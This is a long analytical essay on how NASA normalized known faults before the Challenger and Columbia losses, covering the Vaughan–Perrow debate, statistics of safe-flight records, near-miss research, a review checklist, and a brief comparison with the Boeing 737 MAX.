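At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out Thiokol's new position to the people in Florida and Alabama, who had not heard the argument in Utah. He said temperature was a concern but the data were inconclusive. The managers had agreed that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

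McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz at Kennedy while the line was muted and after the call ended. He told them he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had flown the motor outside the conditions it was qualified for. They told him the decision was not his concern and that they would pass his points on as advice. Challenger launched at 11:38 the next morning.

### How the engineers' own standards worked against them

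Boisjoly took his main chart word for word from the August 1985 briefing at headquarters. It described the danger to the joint, but Thiokol had used it there to explain why the shuttle could keep flying. Mulloy could therefore say, with some justice, that he had seen this evidence before and that Thiokol had drawn the opposite conclusion from it.

The 53°F limit had a similar weakness, because the engineers were treating the same flight as both a warning and the edge of the safe range. Lund chose 53°F because it was the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown, and NASA usually judged whether damage was acceptable by comparing it with past flights. But the flight at 53°F had produced the worst leak past a primary ring in a field joint, and it was the engineers' main evidence that cold was dangerous.

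McDonald said he could see why NASA disputed the 53°F limit, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F, since, as he understood it, the motor was qualified only from 40 to 90°F. Mulloy replied that this range applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called that "asinine", because the huge mass of propellant would stay warm for hours in almost any weather while the seals froze. A 40°F limit would have been easier to defend and would also have stopped the launch, but Thiokol did not base its recommendation on it.

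The engineers also lacked numbers. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, but that he knew the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". He and Thompson had been trying since October to get more data on how rubber springs back in the cold. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) adds that some engineers on the call had relevant information but kept quiet because the O-rings were not their specialty or because they assumed others had better data.

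Marshall's evidence had gaps too. Mulloy cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, but when Sally Ride asked, he said the ring had not been in a real joint. The coldest test he knew of with both putty and a ring was a motor firing at 40°F, and in such tests workers had smoothed the putty by hand before ignition. Neither group had tested the complete joint near the forecast temperature, so the result depended on which group had to prove its case.

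The burden of proof usually fell on the group that wanted to fly. Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to launch, and that he realized only days later that the roles had switched. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Reviewers at Marshall were used to attacking weak analysis. In an ordinary review this favored caution, because a contractor with a weak case could not fly. That night Thiokol was arguing for delay, so the same habit favored launching. This may be why Hardy testified that the discussion had been much like many others.

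Feynman showed that the engineers could not have met the standard of proving that the seals would fail. Each pair of boosters had six field joints, and he pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals had not failed. A prediction that cold seals would fail would therefore have been wrong for five of the six joints, even though a joint that will probably hold can still be far too dangerous to fly.

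An argument about probability could have helped the engineers, but NASA had little use for such arguments. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything," and blames the accident partly on the agency's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis.

The burden of proof shifted again the next morning, in a separate discussion about ice on the launch tower. Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the winged part of the shuttle that carried the crew), did not know where the ice would go at ignition. A Rockwell vice president told the Mission Management Team that the company could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. NASA's own engineers had calculated that the ice would miss the orbiter, and the team went ahead with the launch. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and ruled out ice as a cause of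 the accident, but it thought that NASA had again seemed to want proof that launching was unsafe. Thiokol's managers had no part in this exchange, so their conduct can't fully explain why the burden of proof was reversed.

### What the temperature data could have shown

Much of the argument about temperature was over two earlier flights, the cold STS 51-C and STS 61-A, which launched at 75°F. Hot gas had leaked past a primary O-ring on both, and Marshall's side concluded that temperature did not distinguish good flights from bad ones. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had leaked much more. He had inspected the hardware himself and had seen blackened grease around 110 degrees of one joint's circumference on the cold flight, and less grease, not as black, on the warm one. NASA officials later said that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA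 Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

Thiokol's analysis omitted the flights without damage. It therefore didn't show how often warm flights came back undamaged, which was needed to tell whether cold made damage more likely. When investigators included those flights, they found that all four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

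Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, estimated what this record implied for Challenger. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of an event changes with a measurement, here temperature. At 31°F, which they took as the launch temperature, they put the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13 percent or more. Waiting for 60°F would have cut their estimate to about 2 percent. Their range of plausible values for the risk at 31°F had a median of at least 13 percent and a mean of at least 16 percent.

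These figures are uncertain because no shuttle had flown below 53°F, so the estimate extends the curve well beyond the data. In an online reanalysis by Jackson, which uses 36°F as the launch temperature, the 95 percent intervals for the number of primary rings damaged run from one to all six.

Even so, a risk of around one in eight would have been a strong reason to wait. But at that risk the launch was still more likely to succeed than fail, so even the best analysis anyone could have brought to the teleconference would have failed the test Lund thought he had to meet.

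Commentators disagree about whether the engineers should have produced such an analysis. The statistician Edward Tufte argued that displaying the data from all the flights would probably have changed the decision, though Aerossurance notes it is unclear how much of that data anyone had collected in one place. In *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002), Boisjoly, the philosopher Wade Robison and two other colleagues replied that Tufte had misunderstood the engineers' case, that his chart mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, and that the engineers did not have the O-ring temperatures for all the earlier flights.

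Their reply is convincing as a defense of people who had one afternoon to prepare, but the pattern remains, since the investigators still found it when they compared joint temperatures. It would have been better to look for the pattern in 1985, when Thiokol compiled the history of erosion for Mulloy and again for headquarters. The work required no new methods. After the accident, a committee of the National Academies used the O-ring record as a worked example of trend and risk analysis.

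### Mistake or misconduct

Vaughan expected to find that the launch decision was a mistake, but she was surprised by how closely it matched earlier launch decisions. She reconstructed the evening from the accounts of all 34 participants and concluded that managers and engineers alike had conformed to the culture of production and accepted the cold as one more anomaly. She attributed the disaster to this conformity rather than to misconduct.

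In an afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow objected that Diane Vaughan had used culture to explain what should be explained by power. On his reading, the engineers recognized the danger that night and said so, rather than sharing in a collective misjudgment, and their superiors overruled them.

The two best-known insiders, McDonald and Boisjoly, hold views closer to Perrow's. McDonald told the Commission about the teleconference and later wrote *Truth, Lies and O-Rings*, which, according to Aerossurance, describes untruthful behavior by some people at NASA and Thiokol after the disaster. When Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation. He told her, "You make us sound like puppets."

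Vaughan's article does not name Perrow, but it contains an answer to him. She found that the engineers who opposed the launch had agreed with their managers until that night. Power matters in her account too, but mostly the power of the White House and Congress over NASA's budget. She also argues that the Commission exaggerated the split between engineers and managers. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch to testify.

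Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the Utah room had spoken in favor of launching, before or after the caucus, though he acknowledged that some colleagues said afterwards that they would have supported the decision. The engineers' silence at the end of the call could therefore have meant either agreement or unspoken objection. Hardy took it as agreement. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the Thiokol engineers who still objected said that managers' authority had intimidated them, that they were used to handing over their analysis and letting managers decide, and that they lacked the quantitative data to object further. Only the first reason is about fear. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that managers had a right to hear an engineer's advice and decide otherwise.

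Vaughan's reading explains what people believed better than Perrow's does. A Marshall manager asked about the cold before Thiokol raised it, and Hardy promised not to launch against the contractor's advice. People who knew they were risking seven lives would be unlikely to do either. Her reading also explains why Marshall found the engineers' case so weak, since Marshall had accepted the opposite conclusion from Thiokol, based on much of the same evidence.

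Perrow's reading explains the caucus better. The engineers had not changed their minds, and the cut-ring tests that Mason cited did not answer their concern about timing. The decision changed because four executives took it over after their customer had criticized the first recommendation. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had influenced him much, but Lund said they had made him wonder what he had missed. The Commission had no direct evidence from the four men that they wanted to please their customer, but the order of events makes that motive plausible.

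The readings are compatible on many points, because people with power can make an honest mistake and impose it on others. They conflict most over why nobody told Aldrich. Vaughan's definition of misconduct requires a broken rule. Under NASA's rules, managers had to pass critical problems up to Level II, but they judged which problems were critical. Mulloy testified that the temperature question belonged at his own level and that Thiokol had resolved it. A rule that leaves this judgment to managers does little to catch a critical problem they have misjudged.

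At about 11:30 p.m., minutes after the teleconference ended, Mulloy and Reinartz did call Aldrich. They told him that rough seas were driving back the booster recovery ships and that NASA might lose some parachutes, but they did not mention the argument about the joints. They were following procedure, as Vaughan's account would predict, because the written launch criteria required them to discuss weather in the recovery area and did not cover joint temperature. But Mulloy had also attended the afternoon meeting at which the Mission Management Team asked people to call if a problem came up. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Commission, told Mulloy that after a two-hour argument about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least have mentioned it to the pilot.

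## Why the process recurred before the loss of Columbia

After losing Challenger, NASA reorganized the shuttle program, changed its Flight Readiness Reviews, and flew 87 missions without a major accident. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart over Texas 16 minutes before its planned landing, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. On the way down, hot gas entered the hole and melted the wing's aluminum structure.

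Debris had been hitting shuttles since the first flight in 1981, so NASA had again spent years flying with a fault it knew about, even though it had already lost Challenger that way. NASA may have understood the Challenger accident mainly through the Presidential Commission's account. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, recalls telling investigators that many organizations had contacted her about her Challenger book, "but NASA never called".

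### From forbidden event to maintenance job

The shuttle's external tank held liquid hydrogen at -423°F and liquid oxygen at -297°F. Foam kept ice from building up on the tank and breaking off at launch. Workers sprayed most of the foam on by machine but shaped some thicker pieces by hand, including the two bipod ramps, which covered fittings that joined the tank to the orbiter.

NASA's specification allowed no debris from the critical part of the tank, apart from material lost to normal heating. The orbiter's heat protection therefore had to withstand only trivial impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds. Fragile tiles covered the underside, and tougher panels of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) covered the front edges of the wings.

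The first flight broke the specification, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have struggled to clear Columbia for launch if they had known what the tank would shed. But NASA had always expected flight to damage the tiles and had budgeted time and money to replace them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, it was a small step to treat foam damage as part of the same maintenance. Orbiters came back with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. In 1986 the shuttle program manager, Arnold Aldrich, described a series of foam strikes to the Presidential Commission as an example of how well the program managed risk.

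NASA did have a formal way to stop and think about such damage. If it declared an "In-Flight Anomaly", a named office had to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. The Board traced how NASA closed these anomalies:

- In June 1983 a piece of the left bipod ramp measuring 19 by 12 inches came off during STS-7. NASA closed the anomaly because workers had repaired the tiles, and the review papers did not mention fixing the foam.
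- In January 1990 the ramp lost foam again. Engineers blamed trapped gas and made small vent holes in nearby foam, although the Board's later experiments suggested other causes.
- In June 1992 a 26-by-10-inch piece came off, and inspectors found the largest area of tile damage yet. One office closed its anomaly by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", and another by saying that foam loss was not a safety issue.

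The two 1992 explanations contradict each other, since there was a danger according to the first but not the second. Over time, managers came to treat them as nearly the same.

By 1993 NASA was also closing foam anomalies as "in-family". It had introduced this label after Challenger so that unfamiliar, "out-of-family" problems would get more attention. The in-family label was meant for problems that engineers had experienced, analyzed and understood. NASA had seen foam loss many times but did not understand why it happened.

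Labeling a problem out-of-family could still lead NASA to work on it. After a flight in November 1997 returned with 308 dents, NASA tried thinner foam and more vent holes over nine missions. It closed the anomaly once shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level". The Board found that this was about the level of earlier flights, so NASA was judging success by past damage and no longer by the rule against debris.

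The Board's image of an elastic waistband does not quite fit this history, because foam loss stayed fairly constant over the shuttle's lifetime. The main change was in how seriously NASA took it.

Atlantis also had near misses. In December 1988 debris from a booster's nose cap knocked off one of its tiles. The bare spot happened to be over a thick aluminum plate, and the mission's commander thought hot gas might otherwise have burned through. In March 1992 something gouged an RCC panel on the right wing. NASA attributed the damage to "most likely orbital debris" and flew again, although its safety office was still raising concerns two days before the next launch. Neither case clearly involved foam from the tank, which may be why they had so little effect on how people judged the risk from foam.

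NASA also had a risk study from 1990, in which Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated a 1-in-1,000 chance per mission of losing an orbiter because tiles failed, with debris responsible for about 40 percent of that risk. NASA praised the study but, in the Board's view, never made full use of it. Doing so might not have saved Columbia, because the study was about tiles and the fatal hole was in an RCC panel.

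### The warning three months earlier

On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds after Atlantis launched on STS-112, foam from the left bipod ramp hit one of the boosters and left a hole four inches wide and three inches deep in its insulation. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier loss of bipod foam it had noticed. At a meeting chaired by shuttle program manager Ron Dittemore, program managers instead gave it the lower status of an "action". They told the tank project to find the cause and propose a fix by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. They later moved the deadline until after the flight that followed, STS-107, which was Columbia's last.

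Because the October strike had the lower status of an open action, program rules did not require reviewers to discuss it, and the readiness papers for STS-107 did not mention it.

Reviewers had discussed the foam loss on 31 October, before STS-113. The tank project's manager argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, that experienced people had built the ramps, that the design had not changed, and that the chance of losing foam was no higher or lower than before. The claim about the design was wrong. The last claim was not reassuring because, as the Board pointed out, it meant that the next flight was as likely to lose foam as earlier ones.

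NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that foam would not come off the same area again. The office had counted only flights since the last loss it knew about and assumed that no foam had come off when there were no images to check. It also treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to shed foam, though nobody had ever seen the right one do so. When the Board had NASA recheck its images, NASA found two more losses. That made seven on the 72 flights with good enough pictures of the left ramp, or about 10 percent.

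At the review, NASA's head of safety questioned the argument, and an engineering manager later wrote that the presenters had been "severely wire brushed". But the reviewers settled for changing the wording from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk", and the shuttle flew with the same foam.

#### How much did the schedule matter?

NASA was trying to restore its credibility with the White House and Congress after the International Space Station ran late and over budget. It had promised to launch a station section called Node 2 on 19 February 2004, which meant ten flights in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. STS-113 also had to bring home a station crew close to its 180-day limit in orbit.

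Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, while other employees reported it. The Board believed the employees but formally found only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" decisions, including those about the October strike. In April 2003 Vaughan had seen no sign that production pressure directly affected the Columbia decisions, but a field investigator's report that summer convinced her that it had.

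Schedule pressure alone can't explain why NASA kept flying with the foam problem. In the summer of 2002 the agency grounded the whole fleet over technical problems found on Discovery, and lost time it badly needed. Engineers and managers would stop for a fault they thought could destroy a shuttle. Schedule pressure probably did the most harm when they had already classified a fault as minor.

### Sixteen days in orbit

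Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and foam struck its left wing 81.9 seconds after liftoff. Analysts noticed the strike the next morning. Of the three tracking cameras placed to see it, one had lost track of the shuttle, one was out of focus, and one showed only the top of the wing. The analysts could tell that the debris was large, but not exactly where it had hit or what it had done.

Engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, formed a Debris Assessment Team. After an out-of-family event, NASA's procedures called for an official "Tiger Team" with defined responsibilities and a place under the program's managers. The Debris Assessment Team never received that status, so no program manager was responsible for it.

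#### The Crater model

Boeing estimated the damage with Crater, an equation that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile. The predicted depth rises with the debris's size, density and speed, and falls with the tile's strength and density. Doubling every dimension of the debris doubles the depth if nothing else changes. Engineers had checked Crater against tests with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, but one of the pieces they now modeled was 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the volume.

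The Crater model predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team discounted this result partly because Crater did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile, which was a valid but limited reason. Crater had also overestimated damage in the small tests, but discounting the result on that basis assumed that the model would err in the same direction far outside the range of those tests. The engineer who ran the numbers had used Crater only twice before and had reservations about using it here. Boeing had just moved the work from California to Houston, and he did not consult the more experienced California staff.

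For the RCC panels, the team used a similar equation that engineers had tested with ice in 1984. It indicated that debris striking at more than 15 degrees would break through. In the one scenario where debris hit a panel, the angle was 21 degrees. Foam is less dense than ice, so the team judged that a panel could survive a foam strike at up to 21 degrees. This set the safe limit at exactly the angle the team needed it to cover. Some engineers were uncomfortable with the judgment, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

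#### The requests for pictures

NASA could probably have obtained the missing evidence, since the military could photograph the shuttle in orbit. The Board counted three requests for pictures. The head of the photo analysts asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy. A United Space Alliance manager asked Lambert Austin, a manager in Houston. The members of the Debris Assessment Team all wanted pictures and asked their NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, to pursue them. Rocha wrote to his engineering managers, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" Because he went through the engineering department, program managers took his request as something engineers would like rather than something the mission needed.

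Hale and Austin each contacted the military, which began planning. On 22 January Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, about the request, and she asked who wanted the pictures. NASA canceled the request that morning, within 90 minutes of making it, and apologized to the Defense Department for not using "proper channels". The Debris Assessment Team took this as a final refusal.

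Managers also asked the team to show a "mandatory need" for pictures, but did not explain how. According to the Board, the engineers had to prove that the strike threatened the shuttle, and only the pictures could have helped them do it. This reversed the burden of proof, as had happened before Challenger's launch.

Ham's messages show how someone could doubt the argument for flying with foam loss and still accept its conclusion. On 21 January she told her team that, as she remembered the October review, foam of that density "wouldn't do any damage", and that no one could do much anyway. Later that morning she reread the argument and called it "lousy", but she was mainly worried about justifying the next launch, which she was also helping to manage. Her belief that little could be done was untested, and the Board later described a rescue or repair that might have saved the crew.

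The strike's label also changed during the flight, although nobody had learned anything new about the wing. United Space Alliance first classified it as out-of-family. By 20 January someone had compared the debris, in a log entry, with the piece lost in October, and on 22 January a safety official in Houston told headquarters he had heard that the strike was "in-family". NASA's head of safety let the shuttle managers decide whether to seek pictures, and they were relying on an engineer who was an expert on tiles but not on RCC.

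When the team reported its results, it left out a slide on the need for better pictures. A manager then briefly summarized the report aloud for Ham's group and omitted its uncertainties. Ham asked whether anyone had anything to add, and the team's engineers said nothing.

### How closely the two cases match

| | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Original standard | No hot gas on the O-rings | No debris from the critical part of the tank |
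| Damage expected at first | None to the rings | Routine damage to tiles |
| Status before the last flight | Closed in the tracking system | An "action" due after the flight |
| Written warnings | Increasingly urgent in 1985 | No similar record |
| Time to decide | One evening | 16 days |
| Missing evidence | Tests of a complete cold joint | Pictures of the wing |
| Safety staff | Not invited | Present, but raised no objection |
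| Burden of proof | On those who wanted to delay | On those who wanted pictures |

The Board found no paper trail of rising concern about foam like the one that booster engineers left before Challenger. A few people pushed for more action, including investigators in 1988 who wanted NASA to seek designs that would shed less debris, but nobody kept up a campaign as Boisjoly had. Even after the accident, Dittemore doubted that foam was the cause and said that managers had been "comfortable" with their assessments. NASA might have saved Challenger by listening to worried engineers months before its launch, but it had few such warnings about foam until after foam had hit Columbia.

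Vaughan's emphasis on rule-following also fits Columbia less well than Challenger, because there were more violations to find in 2003 than in 1986. The Board found that NASA had not followed its own requirements on foam. Ham's team met five times during the flight, although the rules called for daily meetings. Vaughan writes that the Board's summary of organizational causes described Challenger perfectly, except for its reference to an informal chain of command that operated outside the rules.

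Charles Perrow's objection that Vaughan underrates power is also stronger for Columbia. The engineers agreed they needed pictures, they had days to get them, and managers stopped the request. Still, power does not explain why the managers thought foam was harmless. They had absorbed that belief from years of reviews, and many had attended the latest one.

### Why the reforms did not hold

The Presidential Commission had recommended changes to improve communication and oversight, and NASA made many of them. The Board found that managers later undid them, largely in response to government pressure to cut costs. NASA gave contractors more work while cutting the staff who oversaw them, so it relied more on contractors' judgment and was less able to check it. NASA's engineers lacked the training to evaluate Crater's results, so they had to trust Boeing's interpretation.

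NASA also cut its safety staff, expecting contractors to take on more of the responsibility. Those who remained depended on the program they were supposed to supervise, and one person held at least three safety jobs. NASA still had no systematic way to track trends, the same gap that had hidden the pattern in O-ring damage. Budget and staff cuts had weakened the camera teams that filmed launches.

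Some of the reforms may have added to the false confidence. The Board thought the sheer number of changes since Challenger helped persuade people that the foam problem was understood. It also found a full return of the layers of panels and procedures that had made NASA overconfident before Challenger. The "in-family" label, which was meant to highlight serious problems, drew attention away from foam.

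The timing suggests that the decay of the reforms only partly explains the recurrence. NASA was already closing foam anomalies on weak grounds in 1990 and 1992, when many of the reforms were recent and the worst of the budget pressure was still to come. It had reorganized the program around the lessons of the O-ring failure without reconsidering its older decision to accept foam damage.

### Vaughan's part in the Board's report

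The Board concluded that both accidents were cases of normalization of deviance. Vaughan helped write the report, so this conclusion is not independent confirmation of her theory. By her account, the Board's chair, retired admiral Harold Gehman, read her book two weeks after the accident and pressed its ideas on his colleagues. When she came to Houston to testify in April 2003, the investigators working on the foam decisions were already convinced they had found another case. She commented on their drafts, joined the staff at the end of June, and wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. She kept giving interviews as an outside scholar without telling reporters about her new position.

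The Board's agreement with Vaughan is therefore not independent confirmation. Its investigators already had her concept in mind when they studied the foam record, and they may have given other explanations less attention as a result. In early drafts, the staff working on organizational causes had drawn more on social psychology and individual leadership, and Vaughan argued with them for explanations based on structure and culture.

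Much of the evidence doesn't depend on her, though. The downgraded status of the October strike, the postponed deadline and the canceled request for pictures are in NASA's own records. The investigators also looked at faults that NASA had stopped flying to fix, a fair test of whether it normalized everything. Thirteen readers went through her chapter line by line, although by her account they corrected facts and wording and left the theory intact. The record is good evidence that NASA's standard slipped again, but the Board's endorsement adds much less to the case that shared belief, rather than managers' power, was the main reason.

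Vaughan had also predicted another accident in the last paragraph of her book, because she thought the causes of the first were still in place. The loss of Columbia only weakly supports her explanation. Feynman had put the chance of failure at around 1 percent per flight, and at that rate NASA had a nearly 60 percent chance of losing at least one shuttle in the 88 flights after Challenger, whether or not she was right.

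## How to tell normalization from legitimate learning

Luck or learning could explain the 87 safe missions NASA flew after Challenger, so a run of good outcomes is a poor guide to whether an organization is learning from its anomalies or just getting used to them.

Accepting an anomaly is sometimes the right response. Engineers predict imperfectly, and when hardware surprises them, they may only need to correct the prediction and carry on. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) describes an argument by the researcher Heimann that organizations can either go ahead with something that fails or waste effort on precautions they don't need. Heimann argues that new organizations mostly guard against the first error, but if accidents stay rare, they start removing precautions to avoid the second. Some of those precautions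 really are unnecessary, and an organization that never relaxed a standard would keep them even after learning that its first guesses were too cautious.

### What a run of safe flights proves

Suppose that every flight has the same chance, p, of ending in a loss, and that no flight affects any other. The chance of n safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest loss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a safe record, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

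p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The shuttle flew safely 24 times before Challenger's last flight. If the true loss rate had been about 11.7 percent per flight (1 − 0.05^(1/24)), NASA would still have had a 1-in-20 chance of completing those 24 flights safely. Statisticians call this rate a 95 percent upper bound, so the flight record alone could not rule out a risk of more than one in nine.

For the 87 safe flights between the two accidents, the bound is about 3.4 percent, or one in 30. That calculation leaves out the loss of Challenger. Counting all 112 flights before Columbia's last, with one loss among them, raises the bound to about 4.2 percent.

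The same formula gives the chance of each safe run at different loss rates:

| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights | Chance of 87 safe flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 20 | 29% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 42% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 99.9% |

Safe flights are good evidence against a very high risk, but they hardly help to distinguish a moderate risk from a tiny one. Feynman reported that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence from flights alone would take about 300,000 flights without a loss.

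This also qualifies Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette. Unlike a roulette player, NASA didn't know the odds, so it did learn something from each safe return, though much less than people there believed.

Both assumptions behind the formula are doubtful for the shuttle. The risk was not constant, because NASA changed the leak check and launched in different weather. Dalal and colleagues estimated that the risk of a joint failure may have been 13 percent or more on the morning Challenger launched. That is above the bound from the 24 earlier flights, but a safe record is evidence only about similar flights, and none of the 24 had launched in such cold.

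Independence between flights is doubtful because people react to success. If a safe flight persuades reviewers to accept more damage next time, later flights become more dangerous. Normalization of deviance therefore makes past safe flights less reliable as statistical evidence that accepting the damage is safe.

### Near misses

The formula counts only losses, so a shuttle that came back with a badly burned O-ring counts the same as one that came back undamaged. People tend to make the same mistake with near misses, which are events that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly by luck. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that organizations learn from obvious failures but find it harder to learn from near misses, because they count them as successes and feel safer afterward.

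In one of their experiments, people judged Chris, a fictional manager in charge of an uncrewed spacecraft. Short of time, Chris had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw and gone without a peer review. Some participants read that the mission went well. Others read that the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft happened to be facing the sun in a way that saved the mission. A third group read that the flaw caused the same problem and the spacecraft was lost because it was facing the wrong way.

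The participants included business students, NASA employees and space contractors. Dillon and Tinsley described the results with Peter Madsen in a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article, "How to Avoid Catastrophe". Participants rated Chris's decisions and leadership about as highly after the near miss as after the clean success, and lower after the failure. Chris made the same decisions each time, and the near miss and the failure differed only in the position of the sun.

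In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked people to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm that had a 40 percent chance of wrecking its wheels. They showed everyone the same failure data but gave only one group a paragraph about earlier near misses. According to the 2011 article, about three-quarters of that group chose to drive on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

Some change of mind would have been reasonable. A rover with a 40 percent chance of failing in each storm would get through three storms only about one time in five, so surviving them would be a reason to suspect that the figure was too high. But the participants who drove on accepted the figure and were more comfortable with it. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they calculate. Someone can quote the right number at a review and still act as if the danger were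 smaller.

The spacecraft in these experiments were imaginary, and no participant would have had to face a bereaved family or a board of inquiry. The results are good evidence that people make this mistake easily, but weaker evidence of how often it determines the decision in a real launch.

Near misses can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios in which storms threatened a house, a Caribbean cruise and an oil rig. People took more risk after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that didn't happen, but became more willing to protect themselves if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The same event can be seen either way. After a secondary O-ring held back the gas on STS 51-B, Boisjoly saw a joint that had nearly failed, while Mulloy saw a faulty seal that a better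 leak check would have caught.

Leaders may influence which interpretation people choose. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA was better at recognizing near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. The data come from real missions, but they show only a correlation, and much else at NASA changed over those two decades.

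A fall in reported anomalies is also ambiguous. In a 2013 study cited by Sedlar and colleagues, Dillon, Tinsley and two others found that shuttle crews and engineers reported far more anomalies on early missions than on the missions leading up to each accident. The researchers thought people had probably stopped regarding some problems as anomalies. But fixing problems also lowers the count. To tell the difference, someone has to find out why each problem disappeared from the reports.

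### Four questions to ask before the outcome

Reviewers can ask four questions about an accepted anomaly without knowing how things will turn out:

1. Has anyone explained the cause, or has the system only survived it?
2. Did someone write down the limit before the result came in?
3. Could the evidence have gone the other way and stopped the launch?
4. Has anyone reviewed the whole trend?

These questions come from the shuttle record and the near-miss experiments. They can help examine a decision, but nobody has shown how well they predict accidents.

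The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that engineers knew what was happening to the foam and the O-rings but "never understood why". Yet the booster engineers had an explanation for nearly every burned ring. Besides fitting the latest damage, a good explanation of the cause should predict where damage will not appear, or how the damage will change if someone changes the conditions.

A limit written in advance makes it harder to move the standard without noticing, but people can still reinterpret the limit once the hardware exceeds it. Mulloy did this in 1985 when he applied the 0.090-inch erosion limit only to rings that had sealed. A useful record therefore includes both the limit and what the organization promised to do if the damage exceeded it.

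The third question is about the review as well as the hardware. If reviewers have already decided that bad results come from a pessimistic model and good results confirm that the design is safe, no result can change their minds. Columbia's engineers came close to this when they discounted the Crater model's prediction of a hole deeper than the tile. One way to check is to ask, before the test, what result would make the organization stop, because if nobody can name one, the test isn't informing the decision.

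Reviewing the trend catches changes that look small one at a time. But Thiokol and Marshall presented the whole O-ring history in August 1985 and still recommended flying. Someone who believes the earlier decisions were sound may see a long trend as a record of success, so it helps to compare the latest damage with the original requirement as well as with last year's damage.

An organization can pass all four tests and still take a risk that isn't worth taking. It can also fail one for good reasons, such as when waiting is also dangerous. The same tests apply to an AI company that loosens a threshold in its safety policy, because the company may have learned that the old threshold was too strict or may only have found it inconvenient.

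### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the plane's nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty readings triggered it on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

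Some of this history resembles normalization. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognize the problem and react within about four seconds. In 2020 the majority staff of the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012, and had found the result catastrophic. Boeing kept the assumption, and later let MCAS move the tail about four times as far in one activation. In 2017 Boeing discovered that a cockpit alert meant to warn of disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the planes. It decided that the fault did not affect safety and planned to fix it in 2020.

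The simulator result is a clear failure on the third question because the assumption survived evidence against it. Within days of the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew that a bad sensor reading could make the plane push its own nose down. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling this and let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In a December 2018 analysis, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The interim plan still depended on pilots reacting correctly, although a crew had just failed to save a plane in those conditions.

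But the MAX fits Vaughan's cycle poorly. Boeing made its most important mistakes during design and certification, and the plane had been in service for only about 17 months before the first crash. There was no long series of flights on which people saw a bit more damage each time and accepted it.

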